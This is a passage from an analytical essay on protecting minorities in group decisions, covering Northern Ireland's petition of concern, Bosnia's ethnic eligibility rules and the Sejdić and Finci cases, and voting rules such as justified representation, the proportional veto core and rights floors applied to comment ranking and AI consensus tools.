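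The petition can also help people outside the main dispute. The Detail reports that members, including a Green, also signed one over welfare reform. Benefit cuts affect poor people in both communities, and a petition can protect them if enough members of one camp support them. Most nationalists supported gay couples, but the couples wanted to change the law, which required unionist support as well.

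Same-sex marriage became legal in Northern Ireland in January 2020, after the UK Parliament legislated for it in 2019 while the Assembly was suspended.

### Reforms to the petition and its use since 2020

When the parties restored the Assembly in January 2020, they agreed to use petitions only in exceptional circumstances and as a last resort, according to the UK Government's *First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism*. The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* then changed the procedure. Thirty members must present a petition, thirty must confirm it after a consideration period, and the signatures must come from more than one party. The Assembly had shrunk from 108 members to 90 in 2017, so 30 signatures are now a third of the chamber, and no party won that many seats in 2022.

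Members lodged no petitions of concern between the Assembly's restoration and January 2022, according to Parallel Parliament's *Petition of Concern Mechanism* (2022). The Assembly then barely functioned until February 2024 because the DUP refused to share power. In December 2025 the DUP and two smaller unionist parties lodged a petition against a motion seeking observer status for Northern Ireland in the European Parliament. They confirmed it on 12 January 2026, and the motion failed. agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* calls this the first successful petition since the one on same-sex marriage.

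The fall from 115 petitions in five years to very few may reflect restraint, but it may also reflect the fact that no party can now act alone. The petition of January 2026 suggests that restraint has limits. The parties had agreed in 2020 not to use petitions on motions without legal effect, and this motion had none. However, the Assembly had still not written the reforms into its standing orders, as the SDLP's *O'Toole* (2026) complains. (The SDLP is a nationalist party and leads the opposition.)

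None of these reforms changes the value of an "other" vote. The 18 others would need 12 allies to lodge a petition, which would only trigger a vote that requires a set level of support from each of the two camps but not from the others. A petition would not stop a measure that harms migrants, for example, if both camps supported it.

CAJ (2021) instead proposes linking petitions of concern to objective requirements on rights and equality, which it considers closer to the original Agreement. Under such a rule, the DUP would have had to show that same-sex marriage infringed someone's rights or treated a community unequally. It would probably have failed, and the simple majority in favour would have been enough.

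### Who can stand for office in Bosnia

The Dayton Agreement of 1995 ended a war of nearly four years in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Its fourth annex is the country's constitution, which describes Bosniaks (most of whom are Muslim), Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples". Everyone else belongs to the "Others", including Jews, Roma and people who identify with none of these groups, perhaps because their parents came from different ones. The country has two main parts: the Federation, where most people are Bosniaks or Croats, and Republika Srpska, where most are Serbs.

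Bosnia's presidency has three members, a Bosniak and a Croat elected in the Federation and a Serb elected in Republika Srpska. The second chamber of parliament, the House of Peoples, has five delegates from each people. If three delegates from one people declare that a proposal threatens that people's vital interests, it needs a majority of each people's delegates to pass, so three of the 15 delegates can usually stop a law.

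In Bosnia, only people who declare themselves members of a constituent people (Bosniaks, Croats or Serbs) can stand for the presidency or the House of Peoples. In the 2013 census, 3.7% of the population, or about 130,000 people, were Others, the category for everyone else. Serbs who live in the Federation and Bosniaks and Croats who live in Republika Srpska also cannot stand for the presidency unless they move. This excludes about 260,000 more people, based on the census percentages. Together, the two exclusions cover roughly 11% of the population.

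Nobody checks the ethnicity people declare. A Roma politician could qualify by calling himself a Bosniak, but he would have to deny being Roma.

Reserving a seat for a people doesn't guarantee that its members choose who fills it. Any voter in the Federation may vote for either the Croat or the Bosniak seat, but not both. Bosniaks make up 70.4% of the Federation's population and Croats 22.4%, so if a third of Bosniaks back the same Croat candidate, they can outvote all the Croats combined. Croat nationalist parties complain that Željko Komšić won the Croat seat with Bosniak votes.

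### Sejdić and Finci

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, had both held prominent public positions before they challenged these rules. In 2007 Finci obtained official confirmation that he could not stand for election. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009) that barring them from the presidency and the House of Peoples was discriminatory because it had no objective and reasonable justification.

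The court later ruled against Bosnia in similar cases brought by Azra Zornić, who had refused to declare any ethnic affiliation, and Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak living in Republika Srpska. Despite winning, none of the applicants has got onto a ballot for the presidency on their own terms. On 4 October 2026, Bosnia held its fifth general election since the 2009 ruling, and the bar was still in place, OKO.press' *Bośnia* reports.

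In October 2025 Bosnia's government set up a working group to draft amendments to the constitution and the election law, with a deadline of February 2026. The group has met only twice, according to East Journal's *BOSNIA*. Faktor's *Radna grupa za izmjene Ustava i Izbornog zakona BiH zaključuje posao* reports that the justice minister, who leads the group, said after the election that its members were unlikely to agree. Some want a civic model in which ethnicity plays no part, and others want to keep a system based on the constituent peoples.

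The constitution's amendment procedure makes agreement harder. Both chambers must approve an amendment, and in the lower house it needs two-thirds of those voting. The House of Peoples therefore has to consent to its own reform, and the people the reform is meant to admit have no delegate there.

### Kovačević and the right to vote for an outsider

Slaven Kovačević, a political scientist in Sarajevo and an adviser to Komšić, challenged the same rules as a voter. He complained that he could not vote for the candidates who best represented his views, because the rules restricted his choice based on their ethnicity and where he lived. In 2023 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights agreed by six votes to one that the rules discriminated against him.

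The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights declared *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025) inadmissible on 25 June 2025. One of its two main reasons was that Kovačević had abused the right to bring a case. He had accused the court's then president, without evidence, of pressing other judges to reopen the case. He had also asked Sarajevo's city council to delete the word "Croat" from his web profile, then sent the court the blank entry as proof that the government was wrong about his ethnicity.

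The court also found that he had not shown that the rules harmed him personally. Discrimination means treating comparable people differently, and when the judges asked for a comparison, he named voters in Republika Srpska. But those voters can't take part in the Federation's elections, and he can't take part in theirs. The court concluded that he was really asking for a different constitution.

The judgment leaves Sejdić and Finci intact. The Grand Chamber repeated that the rules on who may stand are discriminatory and regretted that Bosnia had not carried out the earlier rulings. Joseph Marko, who represented Kovačević, argues in Verfassungsblog (2025) that the decision leaves several questions open, including whether judges will still scrutinise second chambers strictly. A reply in Verfassungsblog (2025) objects that Marko passes over the finding of abuse, on which the judges voted 16 to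 1.

Few Roma or Jewish Bosnians will ever run for president, but most of the adults can vote, so a right that protects only candidates is of limited help to these groups. A Roma voter might still succeed where Kovačević failed by comparing herself with Serbs in Republika Srpska, who can vote for a member of their own community. The court accepted a similar comparison from Pilav, although he also wanted to run.

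### The argument from peace

According to the 2009 judgment, the international mediators at Dayton thought the rules probably conflicted with human rights, but reluctantly accepted them because some of the warring parties insisted. The mediators added a clause giving the European Convention on Human Rights priority over all other law, hoping that Bosnia could phase the rules out.

In 2005 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, declined to criticise the original decision, reasoning that rules necessary to stop a war can be legitimate even if they discriminate. But it said Bosnia had since changed enough that the rules needed a better justification. Bosnia's Constitutional Court was more cautious, and in 2006 it upheld the rule that kept Pilav off the ballot, partly to preserve the peace.

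Judge Bonello defended Bosnia's power-sharing rules in his dissent from the 2009 ruling in *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*. He asked whether two people's right to stand for election was so absolute that it could override the peace and security of the whole country.

Croats in 1995 had good reason to fear a parliament in which the other two peoples could outvote them on anything. That fear is a serious argument for the vetoes, but a weaker one for barring Roma and Jews from office, since none of the armies had been fighting to keep them out. The Venice Commission suggested a rule that no more than one member of the presidency may come from the same people or from the Others (citizens who belong to none of the three peoples). A Roma candidate could then stand, and no people could take two seats.

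But the presidency has only three seats, so under that rule, if a candidate from the Others won, one of the three constituent peoples would have no member. That people would keep its veto in the House of Peoples but lose its say in the presidency, which conducts foreign policy and proposes the budget. The House of Peoples would be easier to reform, since parliament could add seats for Others without taking any from the three peoples.

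Even critics of power-sharing accept that it has helped countries out of war. *Exclusion Amid Inclusion*, a research project on the people it leaves out, credits it with easing the transition to peace in places from Burundi to Northern Ireland. But it is hard to tell which rules the peace depended on, because nobody can rerun the negotiations without a particular clause. Bell (2018) argues that divided societies may need to share power even when the arrangements work badly, because the groups don't trust each other. She also warns that such arrangements are hard to leave behind and can become a pact among elites.

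### Whom the vetoes protect

Agarin, McCulloch and Murtagh (2018), in *Others in Deeply Divided Societies*, describe an "exclusion amid inclusion" dilemma, in which power-sharing that includes the main groups in a conflict thereby excludes people who belong to none of them. 50 Shades of Federalism's *Federalism, Democracy and Inclusion* adds that constitutional design favours ethnic groups that are large, live close together and can disrupt the state. A small, scattered and peaceful minority therefore has little bargaining power at a peace conference, however badly it needs protection.

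*Setting Aside the "Others"* (Wise, 2018) examines 1,518 peace agreements from 1990 to 2016 and describes how some of them formally recognise smaller minorities. Recognition can mean much less than a veto, though. Others have 11 of the 80 seats (14%) in the Federation's own House of Peoples, while making up only 4.6% of the Federation's population, yet they can't help choose the delegates it sends to the national House of Peoples.

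The vetoes do protect the groups that hold them. Two of Bosnia's three peoples cannot simply legislate against the third, and neither community in Northern Ireland can run the government alone. Public opinion in Northern Ireland also favours power-sharing. agendaNi reports that a paper prepared for an Assembly committee in February 2026 found it was still the most popular system among unionists, nationalists and people who are neither. However, most respondents wanted changes to it, and in one survey 70% disagreed that the government functions well.

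Vetoes can also block laws that have little to do with protecting a group. In 2005 the Venice Commission found that Bosnia's institutions had "too many possibilities of blocking the taking of any decision" (Németh and Hispán, 2025, *The functioning of democratic institutions in Bosnia and Herzegovina*). In May 2026, every law that the lower house had recently passed was still waiting for approval by the House of Peoples, according to the *69th report of the High Representative* from OHR, the office that oversees the peace agreement. Some of those laws were conditions for starting talks on joining the European Union. The delay may have several causes, but it also affects Others, who have no vote in the House of Peoples.

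Vetoes held only by the main camps protect those camps, but they also let each camp block reforms that would help other groups, which have no veto. Those groups can end up worse off than under majority rule, as gay couples in Northern Ireland did in 2015, when a veto blocked same-sex marriage.

Giving every group a veto soon becomes unworkable. Bosnia has 17 registered national minorities, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe denounces "alarming" situation of national minorities*. Suppose each group would block one law in twenty, independently of the rest. If only Bosnia's three constituent peoples had vetoes, 14% of laws would fail. If the 17 minorities had them too, 64% would fail, and people who identify with no group would still have no veto. Letting each group veto only a share of the options, in proportion to its size, would do less damage.

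## Justified representation and proportional veto as voting rules

Justified representation and the proportional veto are rules from voting theory that protect groups without naming them in advance, unlike the peace agreements in Northern Ireland and Bosnia, which specify the groups that hold a veto. Under both rules, a group is any set of people who vote alike, and its power grows with its size. Justified representation guarantees that at least one member of a large enough group approves of at least one winning option. The proportional veto lets a group block some of the options it likes least.

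### A place for every large enough group

Justified representation applies when people choose several items at once, such as the comments at the top of a discussion. Picking the items with the most approvals can leave nearly half of the voters with nothing they approved. If there are ten places, and 51% of voters approve one set of ten comments while 49% approve a different ten, the first set fills all ten places.

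Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, reason that when $n$ voters choose a list of $k$ items, any $n/k$ voters who agree on an item deserve representation. The list satisfies justified representation if, in every group of at least $n/k$ voters who all approve the same item, at least one voter approves an item on the list.

In the 100-rater example, a list of ten items protects groups of ten or more, so C's four members have no guarantee. A list of 25 items protects groups of four or more. If all of C's members approve an accurate correction, at least one of them must then approve something on the list, however much the other 96 raters dislike it.

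The guarantee can be met without selecting the correction. If one of the four also likes a popular remark about the weather, selecting that remark satisfies the guarantee for all of them. This is a serious weakness when a group's members share most of their tastes with everyone else.

A simple procedure always finds a list that qualifies. It chooses the item with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats with the remaining voters. Suppose that after $k$ choices, some group of $n/k$ voters agreed on an item but approved none of the chosen ones. Their item was available at every step, so each chosen item must have had at least $n/k$ supporters among the remaining voters. The $k$ choices would then have set aside all $n$ voters, leaving nobody to form the group.

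This procedure can do better than the guarantee. If everyone in A approves one item and everyone in B approves another, the first two choices set aside 96 people and the third choice goes to C.

Stronger versions guarantee larger groups more items. Under extended justified representation, if a group has at least $\ell n/k$ members who agree on $\ell$ items, some member must approve at least $\ell$ items on the list. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) defines a weaker variant, which requires only that the list include at least $\ell$ items that are each approved by at least one member of the group. C would qualify for two items on a list of 50.

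Aziz and colleagues show that an old voting rule, proportional approval voting, satisfies extended justified representation. Each voter contributes 1 point for the first item she approves on a list, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the list with the most points wins. Adding an item a voter likes therefore earns fewer points if the list already has several she approves. Finding the winning list is computationally hard, but researchers later found faster methods that keep the guarantee.

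The same idea can apply to rankings. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes rankings in which, wherever a reader stops, each group's share of the places above that point is as close as possible to its share of participants. A group making up 4% of participants could then expect a comment in the first 25, which helps only if people read that far.

### When people vote on few comments

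These definitions assume that everyone votes on everything. In Taiwan's Polis consultation on ride-sharing, the average participant voted on about 11 of the 197 comments. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) explains why missing votes make fair lists hard to find.

Suppose a list has room for two comments. Half of the participants approve only comment 1, and the other half approve only comments 2 and 3. Each comment has 50% approval, but 2 and 3 have the same supporters, so a list containing both includes nothing that the other half approve. Organisers can discover this only from people who have voted on at least two of the three comments. When there are thousands of comments, few people will have seen the relevant pair, and choosing a longer list can depend on how support overlaps among more than two comments. Halpern and colleagues prove that if organisers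 decide in advance which comments each person sees, the number of people they need can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments.

Their solution is to choose what each new participant sees in the light of earlier votes, showing the promising comments more often. They tested it on 13 Polis datasets with lists of five, seven and ten comments, which made 39 problems. Each simulated participant voted on 20 comments. The best adaptive method met the extended standard in 83% of cases. A plain approval count fell short in 38%, even though it had access to every vote. (The test is strict, since a list can fail it and still be representative.)

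The researchers also combined votes from two Reddit forums, one mostly liberal and one conservative. When a plain count selected ten comments, about 60% of voters approved of at least seven of them, and about 25% approved of at most one. With the method based on diminishing points, fewer than 10% approved of at most one.

These results don't show how a group of 4% would fare, because even the longest lists protect only groups of at least 10%. The test may also understate small groups' disagreements, because the researchers had to fill in missing Polis votes and used matrix factorization, which tends to miss a small group's distinctive opinions, as it does on X.

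### Representation and bridging on Remesh

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares lists of comments chosen with and without a guarantee of justified representation. The data came from two Remesh sessions in the summer of 2024, in which Americans answered ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble. Most questions had about 300 participants and about as many comments. For each question, the researchers picked eight comments by one of three scores, first without the guarantee and then with it.

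| Score | Lists that qualified without the requirement | People with nothing they approve: without it | With it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals ("engagement") | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Text classifier | 10 of 10 | 5% | 2% | 1.18 |

The price is the total score of the unrestricted list divided by the score of the list that meets the requirement. A price of 1.06 means losing about 6% of the bridging score, which seems a small loss for an 11-point drop in the share of people left out.

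Bridging across three political groups left out almost as many people as counting approvals did. The text classifier did much better, although it ignores votes and rates only the wording, for qualities such as reasoning, respect and personal stories. Revel and colleagues suggest that these qualities may appeal to a wider range of people than the three political groups capture. Their other explanation is that the study relied on Remesh's predictions of how people would vote, which may favour the longer comments that the classifier also scores highly.

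In theory, requiring justified representation can lower a list's score much more. For rules such as bridging, it can divide the score of a list of $k$ comments by as much as $k$, so a list of eight might keep only an eighth of its score. But if the voters divide into $\gamma$ groups that each agree on some comment, the score is divided by at most $k/(k-\gamma)$, or 1.33 for two groups and eight places. In the Remesh data, one or two comments always satisfied the requirement, which left at least six places for the highest-scoring comments.

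Bridging can leave most people unrepresented even in the main camps. In one of the paper's examples, two camps of six people choose three comments. Four people in each camp approve a comment that no one in the other camp approves. One person from each camp approves the same three other comments, which nobody else approves. Bridging picks those three because each has 17% approval in both camps, while the two popular comments have none in the opposing camp. Ten of the twelve people therefore approve none of the chosen comments. Justified representation would require including both popular comments.

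With eight places, a group had to include 12.5% of participants, or about 38 of 300, to be guaranteed any representation. A religious minority of 4% had no guarantee in this experiment. It might do better on a live platform, depending on whom the platform counts as a voter. Revel and colleagues leave open whether that should be all users or only those who saw the post. If the minority makes up 4% of users but 20% of the people who saw a post about it, counting only those people would bring it above the threshold.

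The researchers re-ranked old comments but did not test the resulting lists on users. Meta, where most of the researchers worked, would have to run such a test to find out how people respond to the new lists.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

Justified representation counts only approvals, so a group can't use it to object to anything. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, introduce the proportional veto with an example in which sixty people prefer *a* to *b* to *c*, and forty prefer *b* to *c* to *a*. A majority vote picks *a*, the worst option for the forty. That may be acceptable when electing a president, but if the options are terms for ending an armed conflict, *a* is unlikely to stop the violence.

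The economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 that a group $T$ should be able to veto

$v(T) = \left\lceil \dfrac{m\,|T|}{n} \right\rceil - 1$

of the $m$ options, where $|T|$ is the number of members and the brackets mean rounding up. For the forty people, $3 \times 40/100$ is 1.2, which rounds up to 2, so they can veto one option. They strike out *a*. Everyone prefers *b* to *c*, and *b* wins.

More exactly, a group $T$ blocks an option if there are at least $m - v(T)$ other options that every member prefers to it. The options that no group blocks form the veto core. Ianovski and Kondratev found a way to compute the core without checking every possible group of voters. With 100 voters, there are more than $10^{30}$ such groups.

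The table shows what each rule guarantees C's four members out of 100. The middle column uses extended justified representation and assumes that the four agree on enough items.

| Number of places or options | Items on a list of this length that some member must approve | Options out of this many that C can block |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 1 | 0 |
| 26 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 |

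A proportional veto is useful only for choosing among many options, as when a consultation on Polis or Remesh has to settle on one statement. X decides separately whether to publish each note. With only those two options, a group needs more than half the voters to have a veto, so the rule would give C no veto on X.

### Where the veto core rejects the bridging choice

Ten people choose one of six statements. Camps A and B have four members each, and group C has two. Each camp ranks its two favourites first, then a statement that harms C, then a compromise, then the other camp's two favourites. C's members rank the compromise first and the harmful statement last.

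| Statement | Approvals in A | In B | In C | Lowest approval rate in A and B | Blocked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful to C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% | C |
| Compromise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | nobody |
| A's two favourites | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | B |
| B's two favourites | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0% | A |

Bridging between A and B picks the harmful statement, which would still win, by 80% to 60%, if one member of C joined each camp. Under Moulin's formula, C can block one statement and each camp can block two, which leaves only the compromise. A and B both prefer the harmful statement to the compromise, but they could block the compromise together only if they all preferred two statements to it.

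C is a fifth of the voters here. If it were 4% of them, it could block the harmful statement only when there were at least 26 statements to choose from.

### Applications to AI since 2024

People had used the veto core to choose wind farm sites and manage spent nuclear fuel before computer scientists applied it to AI systems, according to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026). *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies it to an AI agent that must serve many people with different goals. Here, a policy is the agent's rule for how to act in each situation. There are infinitely many policies, so the paper represents them as points in a geometric space and measures a set of policies by its volume. A group of 4% of the people can then block close to 4% of the volume.

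In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) start from the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts common positions from the opinions of a discussion group. It chooses among the drafts by the Schulze method, a voting rule that follows majorities. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and voters regard the neutral ones as interchangeable. The Schulze method then treats the 99 as one option, and the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto core, the 99 count separately, so 4% of voters can block the insult.

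The researchers measure how far a statement is from the veto core by its critical epsilon. This is roughly the share of voters one would have to ignore in each group before no group could block the statement, so lower is better. They tested voting rules on 100 Americans simulated by a language model and 100 statements on each of six topics. They gave the rules only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements as input.

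A rule that picks from the veto core of the sample averaged 0.0014 or less on every topic. The Schulze method averaged between 0.003 and 0.011, and plurality voting, which counts only first choices, averaged between 0.013 and 0.087. This order is expected, since only the first rule is designed to pick from the veto core. The useful finding is that a small sample was enough to get so close to it.

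It is hard to tell from these averages how a small group fared. If four voters in 100 rank a statement last and nobody else minds it, its critical epsilon is only 0.03. The Schulze method's average of 0.011 on abortion could therefore mean that more than a third of its choices were the worst possible for some group of four, or it could come entirely from milder complaints by larger groups.

Chooi and colleagues prove that sampling works for any population, but the proof requires far larger samples than they used. To protect a group of 4% at all, the error must be below 0.04. With an error of 0.03 and a 5% risk of failure, their formula requires about 143,000 statements.

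They also let a language model write its own common-ground statement, which worked fairly well for the general population. But when all the voters were conservatives and the topic was abortion, the model's statement averaged 0.278 if it was given only the topic, and 0.107 if it was given descriptions of the 20 sampled voters. The rule based on the veto core averaged 0.001. A developer who asks a model what everyone could accept may get an answer that suits the average American rather than the people concerned.

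### Combining a veto with majority approval

A statement can survive every veto without anyone liking it. Suppose ten people choose among 11 statements. Each person dislikes a different one of the first ten and ranks it last. They all dislike the eleventh and rank it second to last. If each person vetoes their last choice, the vetoes eliminate the first ten statements, each of which has 90% approval, and the eleventh wins with no approval at all.

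Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) discuss a case of this kind in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* and change the rule so that people can block only options they disapprove of and no option passes without approval from at least half of the voters. To do this, they divide a group's size by the number of people who approve the option, not by the number of voters. If everyone outside the group approves, a group of 4% can block 4/96 of the options, or about 4.2%, and a group of 40% can block 40/60, or two-thirds. A group of half the voters can block everything it disapproves of.

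The rules were tested on 319 votes in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 of the votes, simple majority approval let through an answer that a proportional veto would have blocked. In 52, a proportional veto alone let through an answer with less than half approval. The rule combining the two let through no answers of either kind.

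The minorities in those 50 votes were sizeable. With four answers, a group needs more than a quarter of the voters to block its least favourite answer, or more than a fifth under the combined rule if everyone else approves of that answer. Developers usually compare only a few answers at a time, so they would have to collect many more answers to each question for a veto to protect a group of 4%.

*Regularizing the Veto Core* offers another compromise, a setting that designers can adjust to balance majority power against minority protection, though someone would still have to choose that balance.

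### Adding what a group wants and removing what harms it

Suppose a consultation publishes 25 of 100 statements. Justified representation can get the correction that C's members support onto the list, but the harmful statement has 96% approval and may well be published too. A proportional veto can remove the harmful statement but can't get the correction published.

The veto also covers at most three statements, so if ten of the 100 malign C, at least seven of those can still be chosen. C's members may not be able to block even three, because all four must prefer the same 97 statements to each one they block, and people who find ten statements about equally offensive may rank them in different orders.

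A minority's safety therefore depends heavily on the source of the statements. A group of 4% is safe if less than 4% of the statements harm it. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the source broadly acceptable, and in their experiments they produced statements by picking a voter at random and writing from that person's point of view. Among voters who share a prejudice, this would produce many hostile statements. In Turkey in 2017, presumably far more than 4% of such statements would have called for Syrians to leave, and Syrians could not have blocked them all even if they had had a vote.

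A designer can use both rules. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the veto core from one winner to a list of several items, and *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) reconciles proportional representation with a veto core for whole rankings. C might then be able to add its correction to the list and also block the worst statement, if the list is long enough.

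Neither rule takes account of how serious a harm is. Voters may rank a statement last because it is tedious or because it is dangerous, and the ranking is the same either way, so people with trivial complaints have as many vetoes as people with grave ones. An approval also counts the same for a joke as for a correction that might prevent an attack. Dong and colleagues go a little further by recording which options people find unacceptable, but only as a yes-or-no answer.

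Both rules have an advantage over constitutional vetoes and extra weights for affected raters, because nobody has to list the protected groups. They cover every possible group of voters, not just those that Polis finds or an organiser names, so people who belong to two minorities count as a group of their own if they vote alike. A voter gains nothing by falsely claiming to belong to C, since only her votes matter.

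People who don't vote get no protection. If only two of C's four members take part, they are two voters out of 98. They would need a list of 49 to be sure of a place and 50 options to have a single veto.

### The objection from deadlock

Moulin proved that the veto core always contains at least one option. Proportional vetoes therefore avoid the problem suggested by Bosnia's experience, that more vetoes mean fewer decisions. Each group can block slightly less than its share of the options, so separate groups together can never block them all. In the simplest case, with one more option than voters, each voter in turn strikes out the remaining option she likes least, and one option is left.

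In Bosnia, blocking a law leaves the existing law in place, and nobody can veto the existing law. The economist Dennis Mueller proposed an early version of voting by veto in 1978, in which the status quo is listed beside one proposal from each voter, and any voter can strike it out. This is a good reply to the worry about deadlock, but it requires a real choice among alternatives. When a parliament votes for or against a single bill, there are only two options, and a proportional veto would not let a minority block the bill. That would avoid Bosnia's deadlock, but minorities would also lack the protection that Bosnia's veto gives them.

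The guarantee also depends on limiting the veto power. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) examines a stronger right, under which members of a group can block an option together even if they prefer different alternatives to it. Suppose two voters rank three options in opposite orders. Each blocks her last choice. Under the stronger right, they also block the middle option together because each prefers something else to it, so no option remains. Under Moulin's rule, the middle option wins because the voters share no alternative that they both prefer to it.

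### Vetoes in hostile hands

A proportional veto also gives a small group hostile to C more power than bridging does. Suppose five of the 100 statements defend C. Six hostile voters can block all five by ranking them last. Under bridging, if those six were split evenly between the two camps, they would lower each camp's approval rate by only about six percentage points.

Supporters of the veto can reply that the same limit applies to everyone, so six voters in 100 can block only five of the statements that defend C. But C has only four members and can block three statements, while a hostile third of the other voters can block 31. The veto protects C best when A and B approve a harmful statement out of ignorance, because few people then care enough to put the statements that defend C at the bottom of their rankings.

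Hostile voters can also use decoys. Someone who wants a particular insult to win can submit three cruder ones, and C's members will use up their vetoes on those if they rank the statements honestly. C's members could instead rank the intended winner last, but they would have to know which insult the other voters support. Ianovski and Kondratev show that a voter who knows how everyone else will vote can quickly work out whether a false ranking would help her. Dong and colleagues assume that people vote honestly.

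Justified representation is harder for opponents to obstruct, because they can't vote against an item. If C qualifies for a place, a hostile majority can't take it away. But a hostile group qualifies on the same terms. If any four people approve the same slur, a list of 25 must include something that at least one of them approves, so if they approve only the slur, the list must include it.

A platform can reduce this risk by choosing the most civil list that meets the requirement. If the four people also approve a milder comment, that comment can replace the slur. Revel and colleagues define the best list this way, but finding it is computationally hard. The faster procedure they used in their experiments fills the guaranteed places with the comments that cover the most people, and uses civility only to choose comments for the remaining places.

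## Rights rules applied before ratings are combined

A rights floor, unlike a voting rule, excludes options based on what they would do to people. The designer lists certain rights and rules out every option that would violate one, however many people approve of it. Bridging then chooses among the remaining options.

### Why the order matters

Suppose 100 people, divided as before into A (48), B (48) and C (4), must choose between two statements. Everyone in A and B approves a statement that harms C, and 36 people in each of those two camps approve a compromise. If the score is the lower of the two camps' approval rates, the harmful statement gets 100% and the compromise gets 75%. To protect C, the designer could exclude the harmful statement at the start, check the winner at the end, or subtract points for harm.

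| Procedure | Harmful statement | Compromise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging alone | 100 | 75 | Harmful statement |
| Rights floor, then bridging | excluded | 75 | Compromise |
| Bridging, then a check on the winner | 100, then rejected | 75 | Nothing |
| Penalty of 20 points | 80 | 75 | Harmful statement |
| Penalty of 30 points | 70 | 75 | Compromise |

If the compromise had scored higher than the harmful statement to begin with, every procedure would have chosen it.

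If the winning statement fails a check, the organisers could move on to the runner-up, which would give the same result as the floor. This works less well for a list whose items depend on one another. Suppose the organisers want two statements and use the simple procedure for justified representation, which sets aside everyone who approves the first choice before making the second. All 96 people in A and B approve the harmful statement, so it comes first and the procedure sets them aside. Second place then goes to a correction that only C supports. If a check later deletes the harmful statement, the list contains nothing that anyone in A or B supports. If the organisers had excluded the harmful statement at the start, the compromise would have come first, and 72 people would have had a statement they approve.

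X and Meta decide on each note separately, so excluding one note does not promote another. A floor and a later check would therefore publish the same notes if they applied the same standard. A penalty could give a different result. The harmful note in the first 100-rater example had an intercept of 0.46, so a penalty of 0.05 would lower it to 0.41, which is still above the 0.40 threshold.

A penalty can reflect how serious a harm is, whereas a floor needs a cutoff. But a penalty also lets enough approval outweigh a right. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that rights are "side-constraints" on what anyone may do, not goals to maximise. In an example on a Pomona College philosophy page, a sheriff could save more innocent lives by killing one innocent person. A side-constraint forbids the killing, however many lives it would save. A penalty protects C least when both camps dislike C, because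 hostile statements then score highest.

### Carolene Products and failures of the political process

A well-known American argument for overriding a majority on a minority's behalf comes from the fourth footnote of a 1938 Supreme Court decision. The Court upheld a federal ban on shipping skim milk mixed with non-milk fat across state lines, reasoning that judges should presume that legislators have a rational basis for ordinary commercial rules. According to the National Constitution Center's *United States v. Carolene Products Co*, Justice Harlan Stone suggested in the footnote that judges might presume less when a law seems to break a specific constitutional prohibition, such as those in the Bill of Rights, or when it restricts voting or political organisation. He also asked whether prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might stop the usual political processes from protecting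 them, and so call for a "more searching judicial inquiry". He left this as a question, but later courts based the test known as strict scrutiny partly on it.

Ackerman (1985) argues in *Beyond Carolene Products* that no single majority rules in ordinary politics, because many groups bargain for each other's support. A minority can therefore expect to be on the winning side some of the time. If prejudice keeps a group from finding partners, it wins less often than expected for its size. A court that intervenes then gives the group roughly what it would have won through fair bargaining.

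In a bridging system, approval from A and B is good evidence only if C had a fair chance of winning one of them over. If neither camp would deal with C, their agreement should prompt a closer look at the result. The footnote calls for scrutiny but does not exclude anything in advance.

Ackerman thinks the argument promises minorities too much. He writes that "minorities are supposed to lose in a democratic system", so losing alone does not show that the process was unfair. The right comparison is with a group of the same size that nobody is prejudiced against. Such a group would have considerable influence at 12% of the population and almost none at 0.01%. At 4%, C could claim only modest influence, and a person with no allies could claim none. This is a good reason to base a floor on the specific prohibitions in the footnote's first exception, since a right to free worship does not depend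 on how many votes the worshippers could trade.

Ackerman also argues that the footnote describes the wrong groups. An insular minority, whose members mostly live and work among themselves, has its own churches, businesses and leaders. It can organise easily and shame members who don't contribute. He expects "anonymous and diffuse" groups to be worse off, and names poor people and victims of sexual discrimination as examples. Groups that don't line up with the main political divide are often diffuse in this sense, with members in both camps. A rights rule that protects only the minorities its designer can easily see would miss some of the groups that bridging misses.

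### Sen's theorem and unanimous preferences

In the 100-rater example, C at least objects to the harmful note. The economist Amartya Sen showed that rights can conflict even with a preference that everyone shares. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for combining preferences can always do both of the following, whatever people's preferences are:

- choose one outcome over another whenever everybody prefers it (the Pareto principle);
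- give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each.

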